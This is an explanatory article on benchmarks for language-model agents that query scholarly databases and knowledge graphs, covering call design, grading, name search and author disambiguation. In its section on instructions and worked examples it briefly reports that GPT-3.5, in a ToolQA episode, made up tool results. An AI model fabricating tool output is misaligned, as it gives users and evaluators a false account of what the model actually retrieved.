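# Evaluating language-model agents that answer questions through scholarly and encyclopedic APIs

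## How a question is put to an agent with a database behind it

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. When asked where a certain scientist went to university, it will usually give an answer, but the wording doesn't reliably show whether that answer is right or just a plausible guess. So developers let models consult outside sources such as encyclopedias, citation indexes and databases of facts. The model reaches these sources through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of calls that one program can make to another. The model writes a call, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text.

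Researchers test these agents with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. The model gets a small number of calls to a structured database that holds the answers. It has to find the right record, follow links to other records, and decide when it has enough to answer. The main result is usually a single number, such as the share of correct answers. It is hard to tell how much of that number is due to the model without knowing what else affects it.

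### One question from start to finish

*A Solution-based LLM API-using Methodology for Academic Information Seeking* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SoAyBench, a benchmark built on AMiner, a search system for papers and their authors. One SoAyBench question is "Which school did the first author of this paper graduate from?" To illustrate, this section uses *ReAct* as the paper, a 2022 work on language-model agents whose first author is Shunyu Yao.

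The attempt begins when the *scaffold*, the software that runs the model, sends it a prompt with the question and a description of the calls. The scaffold also stores the prompts, forwards the model's calls, retries failed ones and enforces the stopping rules. The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. The agent acts on the *environment*, which consists of the calls, the database behind them, the limits on the attempt and the program that marks the answer.

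The agent has a title but no identifier, so it starts with `searchPublication`, which takes free text and returns a list of candidate papers, each with an identifier, a title and a year. Whatever comes back from a call is an *observation*. The agent picks the candidate that looks right and passes its identifier to `getPublication`, which returns the abstract, the citation count and the list of authors. It then requests the first author's profile with `getPersonBasicInfo`. The profile has fields for employer, position, biography and education. (The published list of calls gives a paper's identifier as the input here. That looks like a slip for the person's identifier, since otherwise the middle step would have no purpose.)

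At least two people named Shunyu Yao work on language models. One is the *ReAct* author, whom MIT Technology Review's profile *Shunyu Yao* places at OpenAI. Another is a research scientist at Google DeepMind whose home page lists a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University, a doctorate at Stanford and a spell at Anthropic. A search by name could return either, but the identifier in the *ReAct* paper's author list should lead to only one.

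Once the agent has the profile, it gives its answer through a *termination action*, the call or phrase that ends the attempt. A *grader* then compares this answer with the *gold answer*, the one marked correct in the benchmark. Grading is difficult even in this small example. Yu (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* that the *ReAct* author graduated from both Tsinghua and Princeton. SoAyBench takes its gold answer from the profile's education field, so the verdict depends on what AMiner lists there and on how the grader treats an answer that names only one of the two schools. Worse, an agent that fetched the wrong Yao's profile and answered "Tsinghua" might be marked correct.

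The whole attempt is an *episode*, and the record of its calls, their arguments and their results is a *trajectory*. Terms vary, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the episode a "trial" and the scaffold an "agent harness", and gives "transcript" as another word for the trajectory. The guide states that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

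### The loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the process a compact notation that still fits. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t. It chooses the action on the basis of its context

`c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t)`

which is everything that has happened so far, in order. A policy, written π(a_t | c_t), assigns a probability to each possible action given that context. In an agent of this kind the language model plays the part of the policy. For the school question the steps run as follows.

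| t | Observation o_t | Action a_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the description of the calls | Search for the paper by title |
| 2 | Candidate papers with identifiers, titles and years | Fetch the record of one candidate |
| 3 | Abstract, citation count and author list | Fetch the first author's profile |
| 4 | The profile, including education | Hand in the answer |

If the agent picks the wrong candidate at the second step, no call fails. The database returns a real paper, then a real author, then that author's school, and the agent answers with a true fact about the wrong person. The rest of the context may not reveal the error.

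Yao and colleagues added to the loop the *thought*, an action that consists only of language. A thought doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, but it joins the context, where the agent can use it to choose later actions. In one of their sample episodes, a search for "High Plains" returns a page that gives two meanings for the name. In its next thought, the agent notes that it needs "High Plains (United States)", and it then searches for that title.

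Agents with the same model and database can still differ in how much they reason between calls. Wang and colleagues have the model write a plan of calls and then a program that makes all of them, with no reasoning in between. This saves a lot of time, but the model has to decide how to choose among the search results before it has seen any. In their sample programs for Open Library, a catalogue of books, the code takes the first result.

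These tests are simpler than many others partly because the agent's calls only read data. An agent that books flights can announce a booking it never made, which is why Anthropic separates what the transcript contains from the final state of the environment. A question-answering agent leaves the database unchanged, so the grader has only the answer and the trajectory to assess.

### Five environments

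Designers have filled in this scheme in quite different ways. The first four of the five environments below were tested on models such as PaLM-540B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long since been overtaken. Their designs are still worth knowing because later benchmarks reuse them or deliberately depart from them.

The Wikipedia interface of Yao and colleagues (2022) gives the model three actions: search for a page by title, find the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, and submit an answer. They deliberately made the interface weaker than the best retrieval software of the day so that the model would have to use reasoning to find the right page.

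*ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different worry, that a model may answer from memory without using its tools. Its questions draw on eight domains, including flight records and a graph of authors and papers from the computer-science bibliography DBLP, and the researchers tried to choose material outside the models' training data. The agent gets thirteen tools and is graded only on its final answer.

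*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes a knowledge-graph task among its eight environments. A knowledge graph is a database of entities joined by named relations. The task uses Freebase, which has more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. The agent looks up which relations lead out from an entity, follows one, and may combine the results. Liu and colleagues supply the starting entities along with the question, so the agent never has to match a name to a record. In the school question, the agent would not need the title search.

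SoAyBench (2024) keeps that first step. It offers seven calls for querying a copy of part of AMiner. To produce its 792 test questions, ChatGPT wrote templates, the authors' program filled them with real names and titles, and experts checked the result. Each question has a gold answer and a *gold path*, a sequence of calls that the authors count as correct.

Questions generated from templates are tidier than the ones people ask a search system. *AISE-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore started from queries that users had typed into AMiner. It kept 1,133, each with a gold path, the arguments of every call and a written answer with links to its sources. The nine available calls cover papers, authors, venues and organisations. Two of them search for papers, one through AMiner and one through Google Scholar, so the agent must also choose between search engines.

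### What identifiers change

An agent on the open web could also find out where Yao studied, but it would have to read a page about the paper and a page about somebody called Shunyu Yao, then judge from the text whether both were about the same person. In a scholarly database, somebody has already made that judgement and stored the result as an identifier.

In OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, "MIT" could match several institutions and "Smith" matches thousands of authors. *Key concepts*, in the OpenAlex documentation, therefore says that a program should search for the entity first and then use its identifier in later requests. The *LLM Quick Reference* repeats the rule as a warning. A paper's record in OpenAlex contains a shortened entry for each author, including the identifier, and the full profile takes a separate request, much as in the AMiner episode.

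Wang and colleagues call this dependence of one call on another *API coupling*. Two calls are coupled when the second accepts as input at least one attribute that the first returns. For example, a search for people returns an author's identifier, which a request for that person's publications accepts as input. The nearest equivalent on the open web is a hyperlink, which does not guarantee what kind of thing it leads to.

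A database's regular structure makes tests easier to build. Because the facts are in labelled fields, a program can follow a sequence of API calls and record the gold answer, which is how both ToolQA and SoAyBench obtained theirs. An agent's sources are also easier to check. Zhang and colleagues concede that exact URL matching is a strict test for arbitrary web pages, but AMiner merges most versions of a paper into one record, so a link in AISE-Bench comes close to identifying the paper itself. A database can also be copied and kept unchanged. Anthropic warns that the correct answers in research tasks shift as the reference material changes, whereas Wang and colleagues could copy their part of AMiner on a given day and keep it.

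Author identifiers are partly guesswork, because databases infer who wrote what from ambiguous names and get some of it wrong. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) attempts to measure how often this happens by comparing the papers under each identifier with an annotated set. OpenAlex also merges duplicate author records from time to time and redirects the old identifier to the new one. If a database combined the two Shunyu Yaos into a single profile with the wrong education, an agent that made every call correctly would return the wrong school. The answer key, computed from the same profile, would contain the same error, so that agent would be marked correct and one that gave the right school from memory would be marked wrong.

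Liu and colleagues describe their task as *partially observable*. Although Freebase is structured, it is far too large to describe in a prompt, so the agent has to choose its next call knowing only what earlier calls have returned.

### Fuzzy or exact: what, exactly?

The words "fuzzy" and "exact" turn up all over this literature, and they apply to three separate things.

A *fuzzy call* takes free text, such as a name or a topic, and returns records that roughly match. An *exact call* takes an identifier and returns that record or data linked to it. SoAyBench has two fuzzy calls and five exact ones. In AISE-Bench, the five search calls are fuzzy and the four detail calls are exact. Wang and colleagues require every gold path to begin with a fuzzy call because users ask about names and titles and do not know identifiers. The search in the 2022 Wikipedia interface combines the two kinds. It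 returns the opening sentences of a page if the title exists, and a list of similar titles if it does not. In a sample episode, the agent searches for "Adam Clayton Powell". No page has that title, so the search lists several similar titles, including the film that the question is about.

AISE-Bench has two rules for comparing an agent's calls with the gold path. The stricter rule requires a single-valued argument to match the gold one exactly. If the gold path searches for an author at "Tsinghua University" and the agent enters the university's name in Chinese, the argument fails, even though the search may well return the same person. The looser rule, which Zhang and colleagues call fuzzy parameter F1, would accept the argument because it first evens out differences in case, punctuation, word form, aliases, list order and language.

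Finally, they can describe how a grader compares answers. *Exact match* normally gives credit only if the answer equals the gold answer, usually after some tidying of case and punctuation. ToolQA works this way. A looser comparison may use an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides how far the two answers agree, as AISE-Bench does for its written answers. SoAyBench's "exact match" rate measures something different from ToolQA's, because it requires both the answer and the path to equal the gold ones. A correct answer reached by another path goes into a separate category but still counts towards accuracy.

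## The calls an agent is given

The calls an agent is given largely determine what a benchmark can test. A benchmark can't test whether the agent identifies the right person if the question comes with the starting record, or whether it counts results correctly if a call counts them. The environments described above differ considerably in how many of these steps they leave to the agent.

### Reading Wikipedia in pieces

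Yao and colleagues give their agent three Wikipedia calls: `search[entity]`, `lookup[string]` and `finish[answer]`. A search returns only the first five sentences of a page, or the five most similar titles if no page has that name. A lookup works much like Ctrl+F in a browser and returns one sentence at a time.

No call returns a whole page, so the agent often has to guess how the page words a fact. Suppose it has found a scientist's page and needs to find where she studied. If the opening sentences don't mention it, the agent has to choose a word that the right sentence probably contains. "University" is a sensible choice. "Princeton" would work too, but the agent would only choose it if it already had Princeton as a possible answer.

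The researchers wanted the agent to use Wikipedia roughly as a person would, and this contributed to some of its failures. They read a sample of failed episodes on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In 23% of these episodes, a search returned no results or no useful ones, and the model then had trouble recovering. A better search engine would probably have prevented some of these failures with no change to the model.

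### Following relations in Freebase

The knowledge-graph task of Liu and colleagues has seven calls. A *variable* here is an entity or a stored set of entities.

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `get_relations(variable)` | The relations that lead out from the variable |
| `get_neighbors(variable, relation)` | A new variable: everything that the relation leads to |
| `intersection(variable1, variable2)` | A new variable: the entities that both contain |
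| `get_attributes(variable)` | The numerical attributes of the variable |
| `argmax(variable, attribute)` | The entity with the highest value |
| `argmin(variable, attribute)` | The entity with the lowest value |
| `count(variable)` | The number of entities |

In the prompt's worked example, the agent must find who designed the rocket engine that burns kerosene and has a gas-generator cycle. It starts with two entities, "Gas-generator cycle" and "Kerosene". It lists the relations of the first and follows one of them to a set of engines, which is returned as variable #0. It makes the same two calls for kerosene to get #1, then intersects the two sets to get #2. It lists the relations of #2, which include "designed by" and "manufactured by", follows "designed by" to get #3, and gives "#3" as its answer.

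After each of those seven calls, the agent learns only the type of thing that the new variable contains, never the name of an engine or a designer. A model that remembers who designed the engine can't just type the name, so questions are much harder to answer from memory through this interface than through the Wikipedia one. But the agent also can't notice when a set contains something absurd.

Liu and colleagues withheld SPARQL, the standard query language for such databases, because they did not want to burden the model with its complexity. A single SPARQL query could answer the rocket question, but whoever wrote it would need to know the exact names of the relations in advance. The agent can discover those names with `get_relations`. The task therefore tests exploration rather than query writing. The researchers kept only questions that need at least five calls, so that the exploration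 would be long enough to be difficult.

### Two lists for AMiner

The table below lists SoAyBench's calls. The published list appears to have an error in the input to `getPersonBasicInfo`, which the table corrects to the person's identifier.

| Call | Input | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `searchPerson` (fuzzy) | Name, organisation, interest | Person identifier, name, organisation, interests, number of papers, number of citations |
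| `searchPublication` (fuzzy) | Information about a paper, such as its title | Paper identifier, title, year |
| `getPublication` | Paper identifier | Abstract, author list, number of citations |
| `getPersonBasicInfo` | Person identifier | Name, gender, organisation, position, biography, education, email |
| `getPersonInterest` | Person identifier | Research interests |
| `getCoauthors` | Person identifier | Each co-author's identifier, name and relation to the person |
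| `getPersonPubs` | Person identifier | Each paper's identifier, title, authors' names, year and number of citations |

AISE-Bench has a search call and a detail call for each type of entity, plus the second paper search.

| Entity | Search call and its inputs | Search returns | Detail call returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | `search_paper_id`: keywords, years, author, venue, organisation | Identifier, title | `get_paper_detail`: abstract, author identifiers, venue, organisations |
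| Paper, through Google Scholar | `search_paper_id_gs`: free text | Identifier, title | As above |
| Author | `search_author_id`: name, organisation, interest | Identifier, name | `get_author_detail`: name, organisations, position, interests, number of citations |
| Venue | `search_venue_id`: name, keywords, category, quartile | Identifier | `get_venue_detail`: category, short name, quartile |
| Organisation | `search_org_id`: name | Identifier | `get_org_detail`: description, location identifier |

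The two author searches accept the same three inputs but return different amounts of information. SoAyBench's results include each person's organisation and interests, so the agent can often tell namesakes apart immediately. In AISE-Bench, the two Shunyu Yaos would look identical until the agent fetched their profiles, which it could do in one call because the detail calls accept a list of identifiers. AISE-Bench therefore tests whether an agent checks a candidate before going on.

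The lists also limit which questions a benchmark can contain. The author profile in AISE-Bench has no education field, at least in the published list, so the question about the first author's school could not be answered there. In SoAyBench, one exact call returns an author's papers. For AISE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues write that their detail calls contain links between authors and papers, but the listed outputs of `get_author_detail` do not include papers. An agent may have to find them with the paper search, which has an author field.

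### The graph of calls

Wang and colleagues turn the idea of API coupling into a definition. Let o_n be the set of attributes that a call f_n returns, and i_m the set of attributes that another call f_m accepts as input. The two are coupled, in that order, when these sets overlap:

`f_n → f_m  if  a_(n,m) = o_n ∩ i_m ≠ ∅`

The *API graph* has a node for every call and a directed edge for every coupling. The label on each edge lists the attributes a_(n,m) that the two calls share. For example, the edge from `searchPerson` to `getPersonPubs` has the label "person identifier". A sequence of calls is a path through the graph.

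Taken literally, the definition misses some arrows. For example, `getPublication` returns `author_list`, but no call accepts an input of that name. The path that answers the question about the school exists only because the list contains author identifiers, so whoever draws the graph has to match attributes by meaning and look inside lists.

Drawn this way, the SoAyBench graph has two starting points, `searchPerson` and `searchPublication`. `searchPerson` leads to the four exact calls about a person. `searchPublication` leads to `getPublication`, which leads to the same four calls through the author list. A path can return from people to papers by going from `getPersonPubs` to `getPublication`. Because `getCoauthors` returns people, it leads to every call that accepts a person, including itself. A path could therefore go from co-author to co-author forever, so Wang and colleagues set a maximum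 length.

The graph also shows why Wang and colleagues require every path to begin at one of these entrances. The five exact calls need identifiers, which the question doesn't contain, and putting another exact call first doesn't help because that call would need an identifier too.

The rule applies only to these calls and questions. Wang and colleagues also adapted their method to Crossref, the registry that gives papers their DOIs (permanent identifiers), and there they classify `getPublisherBasicInfo` as exact even though it takes a publisher's name, which a user could easily type correctly. A user could also include a DOI in a question. The Freebase agent needs no fuzzy calls because it receives its starting entities.

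ToolQA provides four tools for its DBLP graph. `LoadGraph` opens the data, `NodeCheck` returns the attributes of an author or paper, `NeighbourCheck` lists the nodes connected to it, and `EdgeCheck` describes the link between two nodes. The last three use names or titles as identifiers, which is risky because people can share a name. In one demonstration, the agent asks for the neighbours of "Chao Zhang" and gets six collaborators. ToolQA has an author called Chao Zhang, but none of that person's ToolQA co-authors is among the six. The node probably belongs to someone else with the same name, and the agent has no call for finding other people with that name. The agent never has to choose between candidates, but it must still copy the name or title exactly.

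A path that starts with a fuzzy call can also return to one. The prompt that Wang and colleagues use to generate questions contains the path `searchPerson → getCoauthors → searchPerson`. The second search takes the co-author's name, although `getCoauthors` has already returned an identifier, so the agent may end up with a different person if the name is common. The second search can still be useful, because `searchPerson` is the only call that directly returns a scholar's total citations. AISE-Bench avoids this problem by putting the citation count in the author's profile, where an exact call can fetch it.

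### Few broad calls or many narrow ones

*Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on seven graphs from different fields, using the same four calls for each. The calls come from an earlier method, Graph-CoT. `RetrieveNode` finds a node by comparing its meaning with that of a piece of text. `NodeFeature` returns one attribute of the node, `NeighborCheck` returns its neighbours along one type of edge, and `NodeDegree` counts those neighbours.

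Such a list is easy to learn and to move from one database to another, but the agent still has to choose what to look up. To find co-authors in SoAyBench, the agent picks the call named `getCoauthors`. With the Graph-CoT calls it always picks `NeighborCheck`, and the hard part is naming the right type of edge. None of the four calls lists the available types, so the agent has to learn them from the prompt or from earlier results. Liu and colleagues solved this problem with `get_relations`, which adds an extra call at nearly every step.

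*KG-Agent* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, uses a larger toolbox with three groups of calls: those that extract data, those that perform logical operations such as union and counting, and "semantic" calls that rely on separate pretrained models. One semantic call, `disambiguate_entity`, decides which record a name refers to. This is convenient for users, but it would change the meaning of a benchmark score. If a helper model chooses between the two Shunyu Yaos, a correct choice is no evidence that the agent could have made it.

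An agent with more tools also has more chances to pick the wrong one. In ToolQA, Zhuang and colleagues found that models confused DBLP with SciREX, a collection of machine-learning papers, because both seemed suitable for scientific questions. Some models called tools that did not exist.

A program can also choose the calls instead of the model. Amayuelas and colleagues tested one that picks out the entities mentioned in each of the model's thoughts and looks up their relations and neighbours, so the model only has to discard what is irrelevant. The agent that chose among the four calls itself gave better answers on most of the datasets. Letting the model choose apparently helps, at least for the Llama 3.1 models in that experiment.

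### One call at a time or one program

Wang and colleagues compared their one-program method with a step-by-step method that can back up and try another branch. With GPT-4, the one-program method scored 87 out of 100 on SoAyBench and averaged 26 seconds per question, while the step-by-step method scored 58 and averaged 71 seconds.

The gain in speed is easy to believe because the program needs far fewer requests to the model. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because the prompt for the program-writing method contains a library of possible call sequences, and the gold paths come from the same library. The rival method had to generate the sequence without such a list. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of writing a program with the effect of receiving a list of plausible plans.

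Results on AISE-Bench suggest the opposite. Zhang and colleagues ran several methods with the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 150 questions, and had LLM judges rate how correct and how complete the answers were. The table shows the combined rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | When the agent decides | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Each call after reading the last result | 0.60 |
| The benchmark's own workflow | Plan first, missing arguments as results arrive | 0.56 |
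| SoAy | Plan and program first | 0.52 |

The order is suggestive at best, because the methods also differ in other respects and 150 questions is a small sample. It is plausible, though, since the users' questions in AISE-Bench often have no single short answer, which favors an agent that can read the first results before deciding what to look for. This advantage seems to fade on long tasks. ReAct's rating fell from 0.76 on questions with three steps to 0.58 on those with five or more, where the benchmark's own workflow reached 0.62.

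Yao and colleagues compared their agent, which wrote out thoughts about the results between calls, with a version that made the same kinds of calls but wrote no thoughts. On HotpotQA, the agent answered 27.4% of questions correctly, slightly more than the 25.7% for the version without thoughts.

A model can write its calls as code without planning them all in advance. The model in *KG-Agent* writes each call as code, but Jiang and colleagues run each call and show the model the updated state before it writes the next. Their software also stores intermediate results, as Liu and colleagues do with variables.

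One clear advantage of a program is that it can repeat a call. Many SoAyBench questions need loops or branches. To compare the employers of twenty co-authors, a step-by-step agent has to request twenty profiles one at a time, while a program can request them all with a short loop. This matters less in AISE-Bench, because one detail call can fetch many records.

### How much a call returns

A question about a scholar's most cited paper tests different skills depending on the calls an agent is given and how it uses them. In SoAyBench, `getPersonPubs` returns all the scholar's papers with their citation counts. A step-by-step agent has to find the highest count in what may be a very long list, which tests careful reading. An agent that writes a program can find it with one line of code, without the model reading the list, so the question tests simple programming. In Liu and colleagues' environment,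 `argmax` does the comparison, and the agent only has to choose the right attribute.

Long results can also use up the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. This was one of the recurring errors that Zhuang and colleagues counted in ToolQA. Short results avoid the problem but may leave out what the agent needs, as happens with the five-sentence limit on Wikipedia pages. Current models can take in far more text than those of 2022 and 2023, so the main effect of a limit chosen for the older models may now be to make the agent call the API more often.

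### Instructions and worked examples

The agent learns what its calls do from the prompt, so any score depends partly on how good the instructions are. Liu and colleagues added the rocket example because they found that models produced almost nothing useful from descriptions alone. In that example, the agent looks for engines that burn kerosene by following a relation for engine cycles, although kerosene is a fuel. In one ToolQA demonstration, the agent looks for the link between two authors in the network of papers, although Zhuang and colleagues describe a separate network for authors. A model that imitates its examples closely may repeat these odd steps.

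Zhuang and colleagues gave their agents eight demonstrations that together covered every tool, then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. GPT-3 did better on easy questions, answering 43.1% correctly to GPT-3.5's 36.8%, but worse on hard ones, with 5.1% to 8.2%. They argue that a model can do well on easy questions by copying the format of the examples, while hard questions need combinations of tools that no example shows. In one episode, GPT-3.5 switched to SQL, a database query language, after the simpler database calls had failed repeatedly. In another, it made up tool results. Wrong arguments in tool calls were the most common error on both easy and hard questions, and accounted for almost half of GPT-3.5's failures.

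More examples do not always help. In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model records of its own recent successes before each new knowledge-graph question. Its success rate was 28% with no records, 35% with one and 33% with four, and the hardware ran out of memory with sixteen.

Software can also improve the tools' documentation. Two methods in the AISE-Bench comparison, DRAFT and PLAY2PROMPT, try out the tools and rewrite the documentation based on the results. Both came much closer to the gold arguments than ReAct did, scoring 0.41 and 0.40 against 0.27. Their answers were rated about the same as ReAct's, with 0.58 for DRAFT and 0.61 for PLAY2PROMPT against 0.60. Better documentation may therefore make an agent's calls more like the annotators' without making its answers much better.

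### Two ways to search for the same paper

Zhang and colleagues limited their agents to nine calls, though they could have given them many more, because a short list with little overlap makes it easier to tell real errors from harmless differences. When several calls can do the same job, the annotators have to choose one for the gold path. An agent that chooses another then appears to have made a planning error, although its route is just as good.

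The set of calls has one deliberate overlap, between its two paper searches. Google Scholar covers more papers, while AMiner has richer records of authors, venues and organisations. Agents tended to use the AMiner search, which the prompt mentions more often. When one user asked how to evaluate the resilience of industrial and supply chains, an agent called AvaTaR searched AMiner, found no empirical studies, and filled its answer with general works on survey methods and organisational learning. According to Zhang and colleagues, it should have tried Google Scholar first.

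Choosing between search engines is a skill that a benchmark with only one paper search can't test. But the overlap between the two searches brings back, on a small scale, the problem that the short list was meant to solve. If the gold path uses one search and an agent finds the same papers through the other, the agent loses marks for its path. The preference for AMiner may come from the prompt as much as from the model, and a prompt that mentioned the two searches equally often might lead to different choices.

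## Finding a record by name

Two search engines can return different results for the same words because they score how well a record matches the text differently. This matters even more for names than for topics, because a user who asks about "Jon Smith" has one person in mind and the fuzzy call returns only a few candidates from millions of records. If the right record isn't among them, the agent can only try again with different words, and if a wrong record looks right, the agent will probably use it without noticing the error.

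### Comparing two names

Search software usually starts by converting both the query and the stored names to a standard form, a step called *normalisation*. OpenAlex lists typical steps in its instructions for checking an author's profile: converting the name to lower case, removing accents, dropping punctuation and splitting the name into words. According to OpenAlex's *Search authors*, a search for "David Tarrago" can also find "David Tarragó", and a search for "John Smith" also finds "John W. Smith".

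Tidying the text of a name can't turn "MIT" into "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", so databases also store *aliases*, or alternative names. According to OpenAlex's *Search entities*, a search for an institution covers its main name, alternative names and acronyms. Aliases can also introduce errors. OpenAlex collects authors' alternative names from the bylines of papers and warns that the lists sometimes include names of unrelated people, so a search for one person can return another person's record.

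For misspellings, software needs a measure of how similar two strings are. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Then

`d(i, j) = min( d(i−1, j) + 1,  d(i, j−1) + 1,  d(i−1, j−1) + c )`

where c is 0 if the i-th and j-th characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are to delete a character, to insert one, and to keep or replace one. The calculation starts from d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j.

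Another measure divides the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words across the two names. A third does the same with *character n-grams*, which are runs of n letters. With n = 2, "john" becomes "jo", "oh" and "hn". The table compares the three measures, with letter pairs taken within each word.

| Names | Edits | Shared words | Shared letter pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" | 1 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 8 |
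| "Smith John" and "John Smith" | 10 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 |
| "Jon Smith" and "Joan Smith" | 1 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 8 |

Edit distance works well when a name is missing an "h" but fails when the surname comes first. "Smith John" is ten edits from "John Smith", the maximum for two ten-character strings, so it scores no better than a string with no letters in common. Counting shared words works when the names are reversed but does poorly when a letter is missing. Comparing letter pairs handles both cases fairly well, which makes it a sensible choice for names.

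The last row shows a problem with all three measures. They rate "Joan Smith" and "John Smith" as equally close to "Jon Smith", but a user who typed "Jon" more likely meant John, or somebody whose name is Jon, than Joan.

### Ranking the candidates

A search engine also has to rank records that contain only some of the words in the query. The standard formula for keyword search is BM25, which gives a record D the following score for a query Q:

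`score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, D) · (k1 + 1) / ( f(t, D) + k1 · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl) )`

`IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) )`

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the record, |D| is the record's length, and avgdl is the average record length. N is the number of records, and n(t) is the number that contain the word, so IDF gives rare words more weight. k1 controls how much repeated occurrences of a word add to the score, and b controls how strongly the formula penalises long records.

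Suppose an index holds 1,000 names, all two words long. Fifty contain "Smith" and two contain "Jon". Because every name has the average length and no word is repeated, each matching word adds its IDF, which is about 3.0 for "Smith" and 6.0 for "Jon". For the query "Jon Smith", a record for "Jon Baker" scores 6.0. A record for "John Smith" scores only 3.0, the same as every other Smith who isn't called Jon, because plain BM25 doesn't count "John" as a partial match for "Jon". OpenAlex reduces words to their stems, so "possums" also finds "possum", but otherwise it matches only whole words, so "lun" doesn't find "lunar". OpenAlex has a separate search option for typos and spelling variants.

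*Embeddings* let a search engine match texts by meaning. A neural network converts each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The search engine then looks for the records whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. OpenAlex is testing such a search for papers, in which "machine learning in healthcare" can find a paper that uses the phrase "AI-driven diagnosis". This is useful for topics but probably helps much less with people, since a name like "Jon Smith" has very little meaning to compare.

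An embedding search also always has something to return. OpenAlex points out that every paper relates to every query to some degree, so the engine returns the closest ones, up to fifty. The failure is obvious when a keyword search finds nothing, but an agent using an embedding search has to judge whether even the best result is a good match.

The order of the results may also depend on things other than the text. OpenAlex's ranking score combines text similarity with the number of citations, so the more cited of two people with the same name should tend to come first. This suits most users, but an agent that always takes the first result will do better on questions about famous researchers than about obscure ones.

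### Search calls and retrieval calls

Large public databases generally separate text search from retrieval by identifier, as AMiner does in the two benchmarks built on it. The table gives examples from four services.

| Service | Search by text | Retrieve by identifier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | `/authors?search=` | `/authors/{id}` |
| Semantic Scholar, an index of scholarly papers | `/author/search?query=` | `/author/{author_id}` |
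| Wikidata, the knowledge graph linked to Wikipedia | `wbsearchentities` | `wbgetentities` |
| MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia | `list=search` | `titles=` or `pageids=` |

Wikidata's search matches names and aliases in a chosen language and returns identifiers such as Q42, usually with a short description that helps distinguish records with the same name. In MediaWiki, a page's title is unique within its wiki and can serve as an identifier. An agent using Wikipedia may therefore be able to get a valid identifier directly from the question, which is almost impossible with OpenAlex.

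OpenAlex tells programs to search for a name before requesting anything linked to it, but an agent can skip the search if the question already contains an identifier from outside OpenAlex. OpenAlex's *Get a single author* accepts an ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. But only about one profile in ten has an ORCID, according to *Authors Overview*, so most searches for people have to start with a name.

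The search and the records should also come from the same version of the database. Betti (2025) reports in *Author Search Algorithm for Compatibility Between Local Snapshot and API* that OpenAlex's live name search sometimes returned an author identifier that differed from the one in an older local copy.

### One match or a list

Semantic Scholar's ordinary paper search returns a ranked list. Another call returns only the paper with the closest title, according to an answer on Academia Stack Exchange. In semanticscholar, an unofficial Python client, the `match_title` option selects this call.

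Returning a single match is convenient for title searches, because most titles are long and distinctive. The agent reads less text and doesn't have to choose between records. In a search for a person, a single match can hide others with the same name. If the service returned only one Shunyu Yao, the agent would have no reason to suspect that another existed.

An agent that receives a ranked list of candidates needs some basis for choosing among them. OpenAlex advises programmers to compare the candidates' affiliations, paper counts and citation counts, or to restrict the search to one institution, but the question may not contain any of this information. For example, more than one researcher is named Shunyu Yao, so "What does Shunyu Yao work on?" has no single correct answer. A sensible agent would ask which one the user meant, but most question-answering benchmarks don't provide a user who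 can reply.

*AISE-Bench* contains a milder case. A user asked about the research areas of Lianqi Dong at Tsinghua University. With the benchmark's own workflow, Gemini 3 Pro listed interests such as self-regulated learning and anxiety in language classes, which agreed with the gold answer. GPT-5.2 recommended better identifiers to tell apart authors with the same name. Zhang and colleagues count this reply as a retrieval failure. The advice would have been reasonable if the user had given only a name, but the question also included the university.

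### One person, several records

Choosing the right record is possible only if the database has one record for each person. OpenAlex has more than 120 million author profiles, which it builds from the names printed on papers. It first groups similar names under a rough key, such as "j priem", and then works out which papers in the group belong to the same person. OpenAlex describes two kinds of error in this process, *splitting* one person's papers across several profiles and *merging* several people's papers into one.

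Splitting a researcher's papers across profiles makes the researcher look less productive. If half of Smith's papers are in a second profile, an agent that finds only the first and counts its papers correctly will report about half the true number. To get the right total, it would have to notice that both profiles belong to the same Smith and add their counts. Merging different researchers into one profile makes the count too high, and the agent can't fix this by choosing another search result.

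These errors affect more than the list of papers. OpenAlex explains that a profile is a set of papers, and that almost everything else in it comes from those papers, including the alternative names, affiliations, topics and citation counts. The last known institution comes from the most recent paper, so one new paper by a namesake could give a scholar the wrong employer even if every other paper in the profile is correct.

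More identifiers don't always help. OpenAlex added 900,000 ORCIDs in 2024 and used them to link 56 million more author entries on papers. Priem (2024) then reported in *recent bugs in name disambiguation* that this had introduced new errors. Some ORCID profiles contained typos or listed papers by other people. ORCID profiles also don't identify which author on each listed paper is the profile's owner. OpenAlex now treats an author profile with many ORCIDs as a likely merger of several people.

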